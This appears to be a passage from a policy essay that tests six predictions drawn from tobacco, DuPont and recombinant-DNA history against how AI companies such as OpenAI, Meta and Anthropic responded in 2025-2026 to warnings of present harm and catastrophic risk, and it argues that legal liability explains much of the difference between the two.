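Some decisions don't depend on which view is right. Darren Jones, a British politician, said in September 2026 that people were talking about everything from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' share sales. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his conclusion that governments had to step in "either way". That seems too hasty for a treaty on superintelligence, which would be a large sacrifice if the warnings were hype. It is more convincing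 for disclosure rules, which would help expose both exaggerated warnings and hidden dangers.

### Scoring the predictions

The issue lifecycle and the conditions in the historical cases give six predictions:

- Rival firms act together to dispute the warning once it reaches the public agenda.
- Firms contest the evidence, because delay is usually profitable.
- Firms attack their critics when officials can't easily tell whom to trust.
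- Firms offer voluntary measures as a substitute for law.
- A leading firm asks for binding rules only when rules already threaten it, as DuPont did.
- Firms change course only after an incident or legal pressure makes it expensive to carry on.

In the table, a hit means that a company acted as predicted, and a miss means that it had a clear occasion to do so but did something else. The other cases are unclear, usually because the facts are disputed.

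| Prediction | Harm to users and society | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint industry front | Unclear. Industry donors jointly oppose state laws, but no joint body is known to dispute the evidence. | Miss. Rivals signed warnings together and paid for opposing election campaigns. |
| Contested evidence | Hit for OpenAI, Meta and Google's YouTube, all in court. | Miss for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unclear for Meta, whose senior scientists have disagreed. |
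| Attacks on critics | Unclear. Google and OpenAI dispute why Gebru and Beiermeister left. | Hit for OpenAI, in a mild form. Miss so far for Anthropic. |
| Voluntary measures in place of law | Hit for Meta. Unclear for OpenAI, which also asked for industry-wide rules. | Hit for Meta. Miss for Anthropic. Unclear for OpenAI, which changed its position. |
| Asking for rules only under threat | Hit for OpenAI, which asked after states had sued it. | Hit for OpenAI. Miss for Anthropic. |
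| Change only after incidents or legal pressure | Hit for Meta. Mostly a hit for OpenAI, though it shelved adult mode before launch. | Mostly a hit for OpenAI. Miss for Anthropic, which held back Mythos and delayed its next model without an accident. |

Google and xAI have done too little in public, or said too little about what they have done, to be scored fairly on most of the second column.

History predicts how the companies respond to present harm fairly well. Kayser-Bril reports that in the social media trial of March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Meta had already offered voluntary measures after an earlier scandal over users' data, when Mark Zuckerberg promised Congress that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections. OpenAI fits the pattern less well because it published its own estimate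 of how many users showed signs of psychosis, and cigarette makers never volunteered anything like that.

Legal pressure has also come much faster for AI developers. The main cigarette companies settled with 52 states and territories in 1998, 44 years after the Frank Statement, for payments that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Nine states sued OpenAI within four years of ChatGPT's launch. The states had learned from tobacco and social media how to bring such cases, so the delay between warning and response in the older cases is probably a poor guide to AI.

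The predictions are much less accurate about catastrophic risk. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, used tobacco and oil to argue that people in the AI industry could not be relied on to support regulation against their interests. Anthropic has since backed SB 53 and asked Congress to require more than any state does. It has also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which a company that feared regulation would probably have welcomed.

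Yampolskiy collected insults that sceptics had used against people who worry about AI, such as "paranoid" and "luddite". Many came from academics and writers with no AI product to sell, so we can't count them as an industry campaign. Huang and LeCun did speak for companies with a stake in the outcome when they questioned Anthropic's motives. Their criticism was fairer than calling Carson a communist, because Anthropic is a competitor that might profit from the rules it wants.

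### Why the two columns differ

Liability probably explains much of the difference between the columns. A family can sue over a death, and anything OpenAI admits about its chatbot may help them win. An executive who warns that humans could lose control of AI takes little legal risk, because nobody can yet sue over that, and the warning may even impress investors. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to describe its risks, because shareholders can sue if it hides them.

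If this is right, companies will become more guarded about their models' dangerous behaviour once victims can claim large sums for it. California's November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is an early test. In August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had published a technical report on the attack. We could learn something from whether the company is as open about the next attack.

Recombinant DNA is the closest historical match for the warnings about catastrophe, since there too the people doing the work gave the warning. But the biologists later fought a federal law, while Anthropic and now OpenAI say they want one. AI companies have no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health to hold them all to the same rules, so a company that wants its rivals to slow down has to ask for a law. The biologists also grew less afraid as evidence came in, while the incidents of 2026 made AI researchers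 more worried.

Anthropic's misses in the table deserve less weight than they seem to. Congress has not passed the rules Anthropic asked for, so its support has required little sacrifice. Its voluntary measures also have gaps. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A harder test will come if Congress is about to require a wait between model releases when Anthropic has a new model ready to sell.

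The scores have several weaknesses. The predictions were written after the events, so they could have been worded to fit. The six predictions also overlap, since a company that faces a lawsuit will naturally contest the evidence too. The historical cases are mostly famous ones in which the warning proved right. For present harm, the much simpler rule that companies say what their lawyers advise would have predicted their responses about as well as the lifecycle did.

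Private documents would be the best evidence for choosing between the four views, as they were for tobacco. If the state lawsuits against OpenAI go ahead, the company may have to hand over internal messages about teenagers' safety. Most of the states aren't suing over catastrophic risks, so messages about those are less likely to come out, except perhaps in the Hugging Face case.
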